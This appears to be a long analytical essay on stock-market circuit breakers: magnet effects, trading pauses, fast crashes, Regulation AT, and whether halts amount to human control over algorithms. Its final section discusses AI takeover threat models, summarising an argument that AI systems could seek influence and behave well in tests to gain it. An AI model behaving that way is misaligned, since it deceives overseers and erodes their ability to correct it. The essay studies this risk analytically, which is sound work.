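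Researchers disagree about the effects of the four halts of March 2020. MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy researchers thought prices fell faster as they neared the 7% threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that traders instead tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation's researchers studied stocks near the cut-off for joining the S&P 500 and found that prices steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market, although they initially made trading conditions worse.

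The federation represents exchanges, which run the halts, so it has an interest in the result. More seriously, three of the halts came so soon after the open that there was little earlier trading to compare them with.

Single stocks offer a better test because some got the five-minute pauses months before others. According to Guillaumie and colleagues' summary, Brogaard and Roshak compared stocks with and without the rule and found no sign that prices moved faster as they neared the trigger. Instead, well-informed traders held back some of their orders, and extreme price movements became rarer and smaller. This fits Ben's calculation, in which trading early to avoid a five-minute pause is not worthwhile.

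Price limits, which can block trading beyond a certain price for the rest of the day, seem more likely to attract prices. A study of Taiwanese stocks cited by Guillaumie and colleagues found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, by one measure, the upper limit's pull was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. That result comes from a small group of stocks that hit their upper limits during a market collapse, so it may not apply more widely.

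### China's four-day circuit breaker

After extreme swings in share prices in 2015, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The rule triggered on its first trading day, Monday, January 4. The index reached the 5% threshold at about 1:13 p.m., after a little over two hours of trading and a lunch break. Seven minutes after the market reopened, the loss reached 7%. The index fell about 0.04 percentage points a minute before the halt and about 0.29 afterwards, more than seven times as fast.

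On January 7 the index hit both thresholds again. The market closed 30 minutes after opening, and the first halt took up half of that time. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, four trading days after it started, and the index rose 2% the next day.

The design was almost ideal for producing a magnet effect, because once the first halt ended, the second threshold was only two percentage points away, compared with six in the United States. If the market reached it, investors would be unable to sell until the next morning, much like Ben. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments to news and increased volatility.

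Still, other factors could explain the speed of the fall. Sell orders may have built up during the halt and arrived together when it ended. There was also bad news, including weak manufacturing figures on January 4 and a weaker official exchange rate for the yuan on January 7. A ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on January 8, and investors expected heavy selling. Regulators announced new limits on those sales the same day they suspended the circuit breaker, so the next day's rise could have been a response to either. By the end of January, the index had lost roughly another 10% with no circuit breaker in force.

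China is therefore the strongest real case for the magnet effect, though an imperfect one. The circuit breaker probably sped up the fall to 7% on both days, but it is much less likely to have started the decline.

Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, such as China's. The same concern applies to the Korean sidecar, with its 5% trigger in the turbulent market of 2026. Chen would also prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* takes a step in that direction with a model in which a halt triggered by volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price.

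Venues can also keep their thresholds secret. About half of the European venues that Guillaumie and colleagues examined did not publish them, so traders there could not know exactly how close a halt was. But buyers may be less willing to trade if they cannot predict when a halt will start or end. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on which effect is larger.

### Do pauses calm single stocks?

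Three large studies measured what happened after trading paused in individual stocks. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied Nasdaq, Guillaumie and colleagues studied European venues, and Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied Tokyo. They reached different conclusions:

| | Pauses studied | Compared with | Volatility afterwards | Spreads afterwards |
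| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hautsch and Horvath | 195 on Nasdaq, 2010–2014 | 1,755 sharp price moves before the rule existed | Twice as high for about 30 minutes | Wider |
| Guillaumie and colleagues | 8,896 on 20 EU venues in 2016, about 4,250 in the main test | The ten minutes before each pause | Lower | Wider |
| Kasahara and Yamada | 77,528 at the Tokyo open, 2014–2021 | Stocks less likely to pause because of how Tokyo sets its thresholds | 31% lower over 30 minutes | Narrower |

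Much of the disagreement comes from what each study used for comparison. Pauses happen when prices are moving quickly, so a stock that has just paused will look unusually volatile next to an ordinary stock, even if the pause helped.

Hautsch and Horvath addressed this by comparing the pauses with moves in the same stocks before the rule existed. They collected every case from January 2009 to May 2010 in which one of these stocks moved more than 5% in five minutes, and matched those moves to later pauses in the same direction. Volatility was higher than in the earlier cases for half an hour before the pause as well as after it, which would fit a magnet effect.

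The pauses did some good too. Traders used the five minutes to place orders against the price trend, and the prices implied by those orders were a useful guide to where the stock would settle. Hautsch and Horvath's published version, *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), still concludes that pauses help traders find a price while trading is stopped but make the market less stable afterwards.

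However, many of the paused stocks had probably suffered bigger shocks than the stocks in the comparison group, which could explain some of the extra volatility. The original US pauses required a price move of 10%, whereas an earlier move needed to exceed only 5% to count in the comparison. The sample is also a small part of the 1,513 pauses in the period, because Hautsch and Horvath needed frequently traded stocks with no second pause within two hours.

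Guillaumie and colleagues had a much larger sample but no comparison group. On average, volatility was 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower in the ten minutes after a pause than in the ten minutes before it. Spreads widened by 0.8 basis points over the same period, and by 3.4 in the first two minutes. A pause starts when the price is moving fastest, and trading would often have been calmer ten minutes later anyway, so the fall in volatility is weak evidence that pauses work.

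Their data also include June 24, 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU, when European venues paused trading 1,250 times in the sampled stocks. In stocks that paused several times in a row, volatility after the last pause was 24 basis points lower than before the first, and spreads were 60 basis points narrower. Investors also had more time to digest the result during a series of pauses, which may explain part of both declines.

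A trading pause in Europe applies to only one venue, so traders can go elsewhere. Subrahmanyam's 1994 model predicts that they will, moving volatility and liquidity to the other venues. Guillaumie and colleagues found instead that trading on the other venues largely stopped while investors waited for the main venue's auction to set a price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

The Tokyo study has the most convincing method. Tokyo sets its thresholds in yen, not as a percentage. Suppose the threshold is 30 yen for any stock priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen. A stock at 1,000 yen can move 3% before it pauses, while one just under 1,500 yen can move only about 2%. If both companies receive news worth 2.5% of their share price, only the second stock pauses, and the difference has nothing to do with the news. Kasahara and Yamada used such differences to separate the effect of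 the pause from that of the shock. A simple comparison of their data would have suggested that pauses raised volatility.

Their order records also show that prices steadied because traders used the pauses to place large numbers of limit orders against the initial move, often at prices good enough to reverse part of it. On March 13, 2020, for example, Toyota's shares would have opened at 5,850 yen at 9:00 a.m. without a pause. Trading began nine minutes later at 5,926 yen, after buyers had entered more orders. Across all the pauses, about 14% of the initial price movement had been reversed by the time trading started.

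This supports Greenwald and Stein's argument, but in fairly gentle conditions. Nearly all of Tokyo's pauses came at the start of the day, half were over within about three minutes, and the exchange lifted a pause as soon as enough orders arrived on the other side. The benefits were smaller for volatile stocks that had recently lost value, particularly when the whole market was falling. People most want a halt to work in those conditions. The method also compares stocks that were all subject to the same rule, so it would miss any harm the rule does just by existing.

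A recent result for US futures is less favourable. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied news that set off automatic halts in the E-mini. They compared the price change around each halt with the change that other market data implied, and found that the E-mini's price usually moved too far. Traders do not always find the right price, even with the extra time a halt gives them.

### Three fast crashes without a common halt

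Some of the fastest price swings since 2010 took place in markets where most trading had no circuit breaker. They give a rough idea of what happens when nothing stops a crash.

The first was a sudden rise in the price of US government bonds, known as Treasuries, on October 15, 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then recovered. Official investigators found no single cause. Trading in the bonds themselves had no circuit breaker, but a price band like those for US shares would not have helped. A yield change of that size moves the price of a ten-year bond by only about 1.4%, far less than a 5% band allows.

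Just after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, when few people were trading, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar and then regained most of the loss within minutes. Currencies trade mainly through a network of banks and electronic platforms, so nobody could halt the whole market. But CME offers futures on the pound, and its automatic controls paused trading in them early in the drop.

That pause may have made things worse. Many dealers' programs used the futures price to set their own prices and hedge. Without it, some dealers stopped quoting or offered much worse prices, and the pound kept falling in the main market. In a later review, central banks judged the pause a likely contributor, though not the original cause. The European venues similarly lost their trading when the main venue paused. CME's five-second pause on May 6, 2010, stopped the market that was leading prices down,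 whereas the 2016 pause stopped a smaller market that others relied on for information.

Cryptocurrencies crashed on October 10, 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Crypto exchanges let customers make bets many times larger than their deposits. For example, a customer with $1,000 can hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall wipes out the deposit. The exchange's software sells the position before that happens, which lowers the price and can trigger the forced sale of another customer's position.

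Bitcoin fell by more than 10%, and some smaller coins lost over half their value within minutes. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions in a day. The exchanges had no common halt, and trading continued around the clock. Prices rebounded within hours, but bitcoin stayed below its earlier level in the following weeks and was under $100,000 by mid-November.

### Prices often recover anyway

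These episodes make it harder to credit halts with ending crashes. Several prices turned around quickly with no halt in the main market, while others kept falling after one:

| Event | What stopped | What happened to the fall or rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-mini, May 6, 2010 | All trading in the contract, for five seconds | Completely reversed within eight minutes |
| Treasuries, October 15, 2014 | Nothing in the main market | The sharpest part reversed within 12 minutes |
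| Sterling, October 7, 2016 | Futures only | Mostly reversed within minutes |
| CSI 300, January 4, 2016 | The whole market, for 15 minutes and then for the day | Continued after the first halt |
| S&P 500, March 9, 12 and 16, 2020 | The whole market, for 15 minutes | At most 5% reversed by the close |
| S&P 500, March 18, 2020 | The whole market, for 15 minutes | 47% reversed by the close |

The longer halts in the table mostly happened on different kinds of days from the recoveries, so the table doesn't show that longer halts prevent recoveries. In March 2020 investors were reacting to a pandemic, and prices had no reason to return to the previous day's level. No news of that size caused the sudden swings in Treasuries and sterling, so traders soon saw that prices had gone too far.

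A recovery after a halt is, by itself, weak evidence that the halt caused it. Treasuries and sterling reversed direction within minutes even though trading in their main markets never stopped, so the E-mini might also have recovered without its five-second pause.

A halt may still change how far prices fall before they settle. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) describes a small stock market during the crash of October 1987. The market's halts reduced the initial loss and left fewer unmatched orders at the next day's opening, but had no effect on how far prices fell in the long run.

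### What researchers can and cannot measure

The initial loss matters because some people have to sell during it. A long-term investor who did nothing on May 6, 2010, lost almost nothing from the crash itself. Someone who sold one E-mini contract at the low of 1,056 could have sold it at 1,118 less than eight minutes later. Each index point was worth $50, so the early sale cost:

(1,118 − 1,056) × $50 = $3,100

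Researchers can add up such losses for stop-loss orders, for customers whose brokers sold their shares, and for crypto traders whose positions an exchange closed. They can also measure how much of a price fall soon reverses, as Guillaumie and colleagues did in part. For large European companies, about a fifth of the price movement just before a pause had typically reversed ten minutes after the pause. For small companies there was no clear reversal, so traders who sold before those pauses did not, on average, sell too cheaply.

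The same kind of calculation can show what a halt costs people. Suppose that when the market stopped on March 12, 2020, an investor wanted to sell shares that had been worth $10,000 at the previous close. At a loss of 7%, the shares would have sold for $9,300. If the halt made the investor hesitate until the close, when the market was down 9.5%, they sold for $9,050. A fair test of halts would compare such losses with the savings of people who avoided selling at the bottom, but none of these studies does so for a whole market.

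Crashes that circuit breakers may have prevented are harder to count. Buyers may step in earlier because they know a halt will protect them if the fall gets worse. Hautsch and Horvath found signs of this on Nasdaq, where traders began to place orders against sharp price movements ahead of a pause only after the rule came into force. If early buying stops a fall, the circuit breaker never triggers, so there is no halt to study. A threshold could also scare off buyers on days when it isn't reached, and that harm would be just as hard to detect.

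Brogaard and Roshak came closest to measuring these hidden effects because they could compare US stocks that had a pause rule with stocks that did not yet have one. Price bands now cover nearly every US-listed stock, so researchers can no longer repeat that comparison with current trading.

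## Override or damage limit: the arguments for each reading

Whether circuit breakers are a human override or only a damage limit depends on who makes each decision, and when. Evidence about prices and volatility can't settle the question, because a halt might reduce harm without giving anyone control over the trading programs, and people might control those programs and still fail to reduce harm.

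### The case for override

The argument that people have kept an override runs like this:

1. People wrote the thresholds.
2. Trading systems obey them without exception.
3. Officials have revised them many times.
4. A halt hands the restart to an auction that people can join.
5. Therefore, people hold an override over automated trading.

People chose the market-wide thresholds. Exchanges and FINRA proposed them, and the SEC approved them after public comment. It is less clear who sets the limits inside trading firms. Citigroup's traders changed one maximum order size 985 times without approval, so the people the limit was meant to restrain were also setting it.

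A halt stops nearly all trading because it does not depend on the trading programs. The exchange's own software stops matching orders, so a program that keeps sending them gets no trades, even if it is faulty and its owner has no idea what it is doing. In March 2020, however, some futures trading continued for about a minute after each halt began. Reliable enforcement also helps only when the instruction to halt is correct. On June 3, 2024, trading venues applied faulty price bands and paused dozens of stocks for no good reason.

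The exchanges changed the market-wide rule in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2012, and the limit up-limit down plan reached its twenty-seventh amendment in August 2026. But revision is slow. The first single-stock pauses came five weeks after the Flash Crash, while the price bands that replaced them took almost three years.

The claim about auctions is the weakest. People can enter orders during a pause of five or fifteen minutes, but so can programs, which probably enter most of the orders. CME's five-second pause left people no time to take part. More importantly, an auction sets only the price at which trading restarts. A trader who suspects that a fault remains can stay out of the auction but can't keep the market closed.

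The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true, because they would show only that people control the rules. An override is a power over a system that is already running. Some people do have such powers, since listing exchanges can halt a stock and firms can disconnect their own systems. But these powers are separate from the circuit breakers, and no official used one to stop the Flash Crash.

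Australia has a clearer example of an official override. ASIC, the country's financial markets regulator, can order a firm that trades shares to immediately suspend or limit some or all of its automated orders, and the firm must already have controls that can do this (ASIC, 2025). The order applies to the firm's trading system, regardless of price movements. Someone at ASIC still has to notice the problem and identify the firm causing it, and on May 6, 2010, US regulators could not see who was selling.

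### The case for damage limit

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. A machine pulls the trigger.
2. The halt stops prices, but nobody examines or changes the algorithms.
3. Trading resumes by default after a few minutes.
4. Automated trading has kept its place in the market.
5. Therefore, halts only cap the harm that automated trading can do.

Machines trigger nearly all the halts, and officials could not have deliberated over each of the 10,763 single-stock pauses of 2025. But automatic triggering does not rule out human override, because a machine can carry out a decision that a person has already made.

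A halt also does nothing to the algorithms themselves, and a paused stock can reopen before anyone finds out which programs were selling. Between crises, other rules do cover the algorithms. US brokers must run automatic checks on their orders, and European firms must test their trading systems and assess them every year. The SEC also treated Knight Capital's failure to retest old code as part of the firm's breach. In each case, though, the firm mainly examines its own algorithms.

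The most telling of these premises is that trading resumes by default, even if nobody understands what went wrong. When E-mini trading resumed after a five-second pause on May 6, 2010, the fund company's sell program was still running, and it sold roughly 40,000 more contracts. There are exceptions. A 20% fall closes the market for the day, and a firm that trips Nasdaq's kill switch must explain why it is safe to reconnect.

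The remaining premise concerns what regulators did about automated trading itself. They had at least two good opportunities to go beyond halts, in 2011 and 2015.

### What the advisory committee wanted in 2011

The SEC and CFTC set up a joint committee days after the Flash Crash. Its eight members included three former heads of the two regulators. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) contains 14 proposals:

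| Subject | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Halts, cancelled trades and stub quotes | 5 |
| Brokers' control over the orders they send to exchanges | 2 |
| Encouraging firms to keep offering to buy and sell, and routing orders | 5 |
| Better information about orders and trades | 2 |

The committee accepted that fast automated trading now dominated the market. It warned that order books could empty quickly even on an ordinary day, because programs can cancel orders instantly, and it wanted the market's design to account for this. It made no separate recommendations on high-frequency trading, but several of its ideas would have affected high-frequency firms, such as charging for large numbers of cancelled orders and encouraging market makers to keep their quotes close to the market price. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* described the committee as softer on these firms than some had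 expected.

The committee's ideas about halts were adopted more than its other ideas. It supported adding price bands to the single-stock pauses. It also asked regulators to consider basing market-wide halts on the S&P 500 and cutting the first halt to as little as ten minutes. The exchanges soon added price bands, based market-wide halts on the S&P 500 and cut the first halt to 15 minutes.

One of its other ideas came much closer to an override. The committee questioned whether regulators should ever let a program for large orders use unlimited market orders, or trade far below the current price, "without a pause for human review". Such a rule would make the program itself wait for a person. It might have interrupted the sell program on May 6, since Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of that program's orders were market orders. But the committee only raised the question, and formally recommended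 that regulators weigh the costs and benefits of restricting such strategies.

It was firmer about supervision and asked the CFTC to impose strict duties on brokers that send algorithmic orders to futures exchanges. Firms would have to show that they had carefully considered how an algorithm would behave in a volatile market.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The CFTC tried to regulate the algorithms more directly with its proposed *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT. It would have required controls on orders at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. According to the futures industry association FIA (2016), firms would also have had to set standards for developing, testing and monitoring their algorithms, and train the staff who worked on them.

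The most disputed part of the proposed rule concerned source code, the instructions that programmers write. This code may be a trading firm's most valuable secret. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) explains that each firm covered by the rule would have had to keep all its code in a repository and open it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request.

Firms and trade associations objected to this, to the three layers of controls and to the registration of firms that held no customers' money. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) softened the proposal. The CFTC thought some critics had wrongly assumed that it meant firms to hand over all their code routinely. It also added a minimum trading volume, which would have limited the rule to about 120 firms. Some critics had estimated that the original version could force thousands to register.

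The CFTC abandoned both versions on June 25, 2020, by a vote of 3–2. That day it also voted 4–1 to propose three broad principles for futures exchanges, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). Under the principles, exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must put risk controls on all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

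| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | 2020 approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must control orders | Trading firms, brokers and exchanges | Trading firms or their brokers, and exchanges | Exchanges |
| New registration of trading firms | Yes | Only above a minimum trading volume | No |
| CFTC access to source code | On request | By subpoena, or a special request approved by the commissioners | Only by subpoena |
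| Controls | Types listed in the rule | Types listed in the rule, with more flexibility | Any that are reasonably designed |

The commissioners set out their reasons in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that a list of controls written in 2015 would soon be out of date, and that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz believed that every futures exchange already had suitable controls, and called access to source code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional".

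Rostin Behnam opposed both the principles and the withdrawal of Regulation AT. He thought the principles required almost nothing new. They were three sentences long, compared with more than six pages for Regulation AT. He also warned that vague rules leave exchanges unsure of their duties until something goes wrong and the regulator punishes them. Dan Berkovitz voted for the principles but against the withdrawal. He conceded that parts of Regulation AT may have gone too far, but thought a good system needed controls at several points between the trading firm and the exchange.

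Tarbert had a point about lists going out of date. The market-wide halts of the 1990s used point thresholds that became far too sensitive as share prices rose. But the exchanges eventually solved that problem by having the levels recalculated every day, so a detailed rule can include a way to stay current. If Quintenz and Behnam were right that exchanges already did what the principles required, replacing Regulation AT with those principles changed little about how algorithms were supervised.

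Access to source code would not have given officials an override either, because reading code takes far longer than a crash, and much of the reading would have happened afterwards. It also might not have revealed a fault like Knight's. Regulation AT covered futures, so it would not have applied to Knight's share trading. A similar rule for brokers would have given officials the router's new code, but they could not have learned from it that one of eight servers was still running the old version.

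Other countries have asked more of trading firms. In Australia, a firm's automated order system must be certified before use and reviewed every year. In August 2025, ASIC proposed extending its rules to how firms develop, test and monitor individual algorithms, and requiring a kill switch for algorithms that misbehave. It planned to make the new rules by March 31, 2026. The claim that nobody examines the algorithms is therefore strongest for US futures.

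### How much trading is automated now

Tarbert noted in 2020 that 96% of futures trading took place electronically. This figure is easy to misread, because it includes people who type in their own orders. ASIC's estimates from 2025 are a better guide to automation, since they count only trading by algorithm:

| Australian market | Share of trading by algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| Listed shares | About 85% |
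| Futures on the SPI 200 share index | 94% |
| Three-year Treasury bond futures | 46% |

Recent US figures are less complete. The consultancy Coalition Greenwich found that investment firms going into 2026 sent nearly 40% of their orders through algorithms. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* describes a 2025 survey in which about 63% of hedge funds relied on algorithms for more than half of their trading. Both surveys leave out the high-frequency traders on the other side of many of these investors' trades. Soon after the Flash Crash, Keller's *Robocops* put high-frequency trading alone at 60% to 70% of daily US trades.

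These figures measure different things, so they can't show how fast automation has grown in the United States, but none of them suggests that the halts reduced it. PYMNTS's *NYSE Sees Record Message Volumes as AI Fuels Trading* reports that on several days in April 2025, the NYSE's exchanges handled over a trillion messages.

The survival of automated trading is weak evidence that people lack control over it, because regulators who could restrict it but thought it worth having would also leave it in place. Tarbert credited electronic trading with narrower spreads and lower costs, and noted that electronic markets stayed open during the pandemic while trading floors had to close. Officials have sometimes restricted a kind of automated trading when they wanted to. South Korea still restricts program trading, and the NYSE did so until it decided the restrictions weren't useful.

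But Tarbert also wrote that "swimming against the tide" of electronic markets was not an option. A regulator who believes that is not quite free to vote against automated trading. The vote on Regulation AT fits either reading. Three commissioners may have judged that its costs outweighed its benefits, or may have given way to an industry that the market could no longer do without.

### Control exercised in advance

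A middle position is that a pre-set stop is human control exercised in advance. Suppose a customer tells a bank to refuse any payment over $1,000, and months later the bank's software refuses a $5,000 payment that the customer doesn't know about. The refusal was still the customer's decision. Similarly, officials who chose a 7% threshold have decided that trading should stop when the market reaches it, even if none of them is watching.

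Decisions about fast events may have to be made in advance to take effect in time. The steep part of the Flash Crash was over before a regulator could have gathered and weighed the evidence, whereas the people who designed the price bands had months to read objections and compare alternatives. People with discretion to intervene can also be absent when they are needed, as the London Metal Exchange's managers were during the early hours of the nickel squeeze. The advisory committee wanted more rules designed "on an ex ante basis", meaning before the event.

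However, advance decisions can become outdated. The bank customer may want to pay a $5,000 deposit on a flat in July and find that the January instruction blocks it. The fixed point thresholds of the early market-wide halts became outdated in much the same way. The customer can phone the bank and lift the limit, but officials at a listing exchange can't keep a stock trading once its 15-second limit state has run out.

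The most serious objection is that a pre-set stop covers only failures that someone foresaw. In September and October 2019, the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on US dollar interest rates, rose tenfold. Exchanges can slow down or lose connections when programs send too many messages, but a price limit does nothing if prices barely move. Behnam said that rules on message limits could well have prevented the episode. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and began to disconnect repeat offenders only after the surge.

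Defenders of pre-set stops can reply that a price trigger doesn't require anyone to predict or diagnose the cause of a rapid fall in share prices. The exchanges redesigned the market-wide halt because of the Flash Crash, but a pandemic first triggered it, eight years after its approval.

The reply is right about causes, but people must still foresee the symptom, because someone has to decide whether the machine should measure prices, messages, a firm's total positions or something else. A working limit on total positions would have stopped Knight within seconds, without anyone knowing about the old code. But the NYSE had no check for missing auctions in January 2023. Each new measurement covers more failures, but there will always be some that nobody thought to measure.

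The reply also works better for stopping than for restarting. A machine can stop trading without identifying the cause, but if it restarts trading the same way, the problem may still be there. The advisory committee saw this danger in CME's five-second pause. It thought the pause had worked well on May 6, but worried that another crisis might bring a series of short stops, with time only for programs to respond. It recommended that the CFTC and the futures exchanges consider a longer stop if five seconds did not bring buyers back.

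A pre-set stop can thus leave room for human judgement instead of replacing it. Nasdaq's kill switch leaves the most room, since software disconnects the firm instantly but only a person can reconnect it. The price bands leave the least, because both the stop and the restart normally follow a fixed procedure.

### One crash, one day and the rules

Much of the disagreement fades once control over a single crash is separated from control over a trading day and control over the rules.

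During a fast crash, people have very little control over the market as a whole. In the Flash Crash, software triggered every pause that took effect. Staff at a trading firm can stop their own orders if they recognise the problem, as Citigroup's trader did after 14 minutes, but nobody can stop everyone else's algorithms at that speed. The damage-limit reading is nearly right here, and leaves out only the fact that people chose the limits.

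Over a trading day, officials have the discretion to halt a stock, cancel trades or, in an extreme case, close an exchange. These powers come closest to an override, but officials often use them late. On October 15, 2026, for example, Korea's main financial regulator scheduled its emergency meeting for after the halts were due to end.

Control over the rules is the strongest of the three and the slowest. Regulators can change what every trading venue must do, and have done so repeatedly, but they also spent four and a half years on Regulation AT before dropping it. The override reading is most convincing at this level, although people are overriding the design of the market rather than a running program.

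The four questions about any halt have different answers for each of the main stops:

| | Who decides to stop? | How fast does it take effect? | What exactly stops? | Who decides when and how trading restarts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US price bands | Exchanges chose the percentages; software applies them | Bands block trades immediately; a pause follows after 15 seconds | Trades outside the band, then all trading in that stock | The listing exchange, through an auction after about five minutes |
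| US market-wide halts | Exchanges chose the thresholds; software detects the fall | Almost immediately for stocks; about a minute for futures in 2020 | All US stocks, with options and index futures | A 15-minute timer, then auctions; the next trading day after a 20% fall |
| Nasdaq's kill switch | The firm chose the limit; software applies it | As soon as the firm passes its limit | That firm's orders on Nasdaq | Nasdaq's staff, once the firm has explained itself |
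| European firms' kill function | The firm's staff, on their own judgement | Immediately, once someone sees the need | That firm's open orders | The firm |
| Korean sidecars | The exchange chose the thresholds; software applies them | After one minute beyond the threshold | Program orders in the direction of the move | A five-minute timer |
| Trade cancellation | Exchange officials, mostly within published thresholds | Usually hours after the trades | Nothing; it reverses completed trades | No restart is needed |

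## What the halts can and cannot show about losing control to AI

Some AI researchers fear that people could gradually lose control of society as they hand more decisions to automated systems. Trading halts look like evidence against this, because traders handed most trading to fast programs, the programs did visible harm, and people then imposed limits.

### How control might slip away

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an influential version of the fear in the essay *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). The essay starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can use trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes, because reports are easy to count. But the number also falls if victims stop reporting crimes, which doesn't make anyone safer.

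Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies to hit any measurable target. Christiano expects people to notice the problems and fix them "for a while" with better measures and extra restrictions. He thinks the systems will eventually become too complex for people to work out the fixes, so people will automate that job too, using new systems that also pursue something measurable. Many people will be getting richer in the meantime, and there may never be a moment when most of them agree that something has gone badly wrong.

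The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and such systems would behave well in tests because good behaviour earns them more influence. If society came to depend on them, a shock such as a war or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover.

In the later paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that incentives could erode human control even if each AI system does what its designers intend, according to a summary in EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*.

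Christiano was describing a possible danger, and in the comments below the essay gave avoiding catastrophe as the median outcome. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that a world only partly under human control would last. Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo much of the earlier harm, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything.

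### The argument from trading halts

A sceptic could say that stock markets have already tested the first half of the story of losing control to AI. Competition on speed gives firms a reason to remove human judgement from trading. Firms also rely on measures that can fail, such as the trading volume that set the pace of the sell program on May 6, 2010.

People responded to algorithmic crashes with pauses and price bands, and the exchanges revised thresholds that had become too sensitive. They did this without understanding every trading program, which suggests that people can limit a system they can't fully follow.

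The SEC sometimes acted before a disaster. It proposed the Market Access Rule nearly four months before the Flash Crash, and it approved overnight price bands before the exchanges began trading overnight.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks competition always defeats regulation, but a weaker one to Christiano. His story includes a period in which people recognise problems and successfully restrict the systems that cause them, and price bands could belong to that period.

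### How far the halts should change anyone's mind

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. Suppose that either people will stay able to correct automated systems as the systems become more capable ("lasting control"), or they will slowly lose that ability ("gradual loss").

The following probabilities are invented for illustration. Under lasting control, regulators would very probably impose trading halts after a visible crash, so give that a probability of 0.9. Under gradual loss they would probably do so too, since the systems are still simple and the harm is obvious, so give that 0.7. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

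0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3

Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put lasting control at:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

Someone who started at 80% should move to about 84%. The halts count in favour of lasting control, but only slightly.

The result depends on the second number. A sceptic who thinks gradual loss would have left regulators too weak to act might lower it from 0.7 to 0.3, which would make the ratio 3 and move the person who started at 50% to 75%. But Christiano's essay predicts early restrictions, so 0.3 is hard to defend as a reading of it. If both numbers are 0.9, the halts provide no evidence either way.

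Counting each new halt rule as independent evidence would also be a mistake. Multiplying four likelihood ratios of 1.3 gives almost 3, but this overstates the evidence because the rules of 1988, 2010, 2012 and 2026 came from much the same institutions dealing with much the same problem. Once regulators have adopted one halt, the next is less surprising under either hypothesis.

### Evidence that would count for more

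Other observations would separate the hypotheses better, because gradual loss makes them harder to explain. These probabilities are also invented:

| Observation | If control lasts | If control is slipping | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators impose halts after a visible crash | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Regulators impose a lasting limit against the industry's interest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
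| Regulators bring about a lasting cut in automation | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 |

US regulators have not brought about a lasting cut in automated trading. That sounds damning, but a cut was unlikely under either hypothesis, so its absence says little. The probability of seeing no cut is 0.8 if control lasts and 0.95 if it is slipping, a ratio of about 0.84. If the two observations are otherwise independent, the halts and the missing cut together give:

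1.29 × 0.84 ≈ 1.08

Someone who started at 50% would end at 52%.

Limits that the industry opposed have a mixed record. The NYSE's collar lasted 17 years and South Korea still has its sidecar, but the CFTC dropped Regulation AT after trading firms objected. The main US halts are a poor test of whether limits can survive industry opposition, because the exchanges proposed them, and exchanges and brokers have their own reasons to prefer an orderly market. A better test would be a case where officials concluded that some kind of automation did more harm than good and then tried to remove it.

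Successful halts might also make the larger problem harder to notice. Christiano points out that people who are good at containing small failures may get no medium-sized ones to warn them. Each of the thousands of US trading pauses in 2025 may have prevented some harm and so reduced the pressure to examine the programs involved. There is no direct evidence that this has happened in markets, but the possibility means that a long run without a severe crash could fit either hypothesis.

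### What made the market halts possible

Halts have worked as well as they have partly because markets have four features that other automated systems may lack:

- Every order has to pass through a venue that must obey the halt.
- Prices provide an alarm.
- People can reverse many of the losses.
- The programs do not resist.

Regulators had to create a common halt for US stocks. Currency dealers had none when the pound plunged in 2016. AI systems may be more like currencies, because a company that has published a model can switch it off on its own computers but can't switch off everyone else's copies.

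Prices are an unusually good warning signal because they update constantly and everyone can see them. Even so, they did not reveal Knight Capital's faulty router in time, and slow declines do not trigger price bands. A gradual loss of control to AI could also go unnoticed, especially since there is no agreed measure of how much control people still have.

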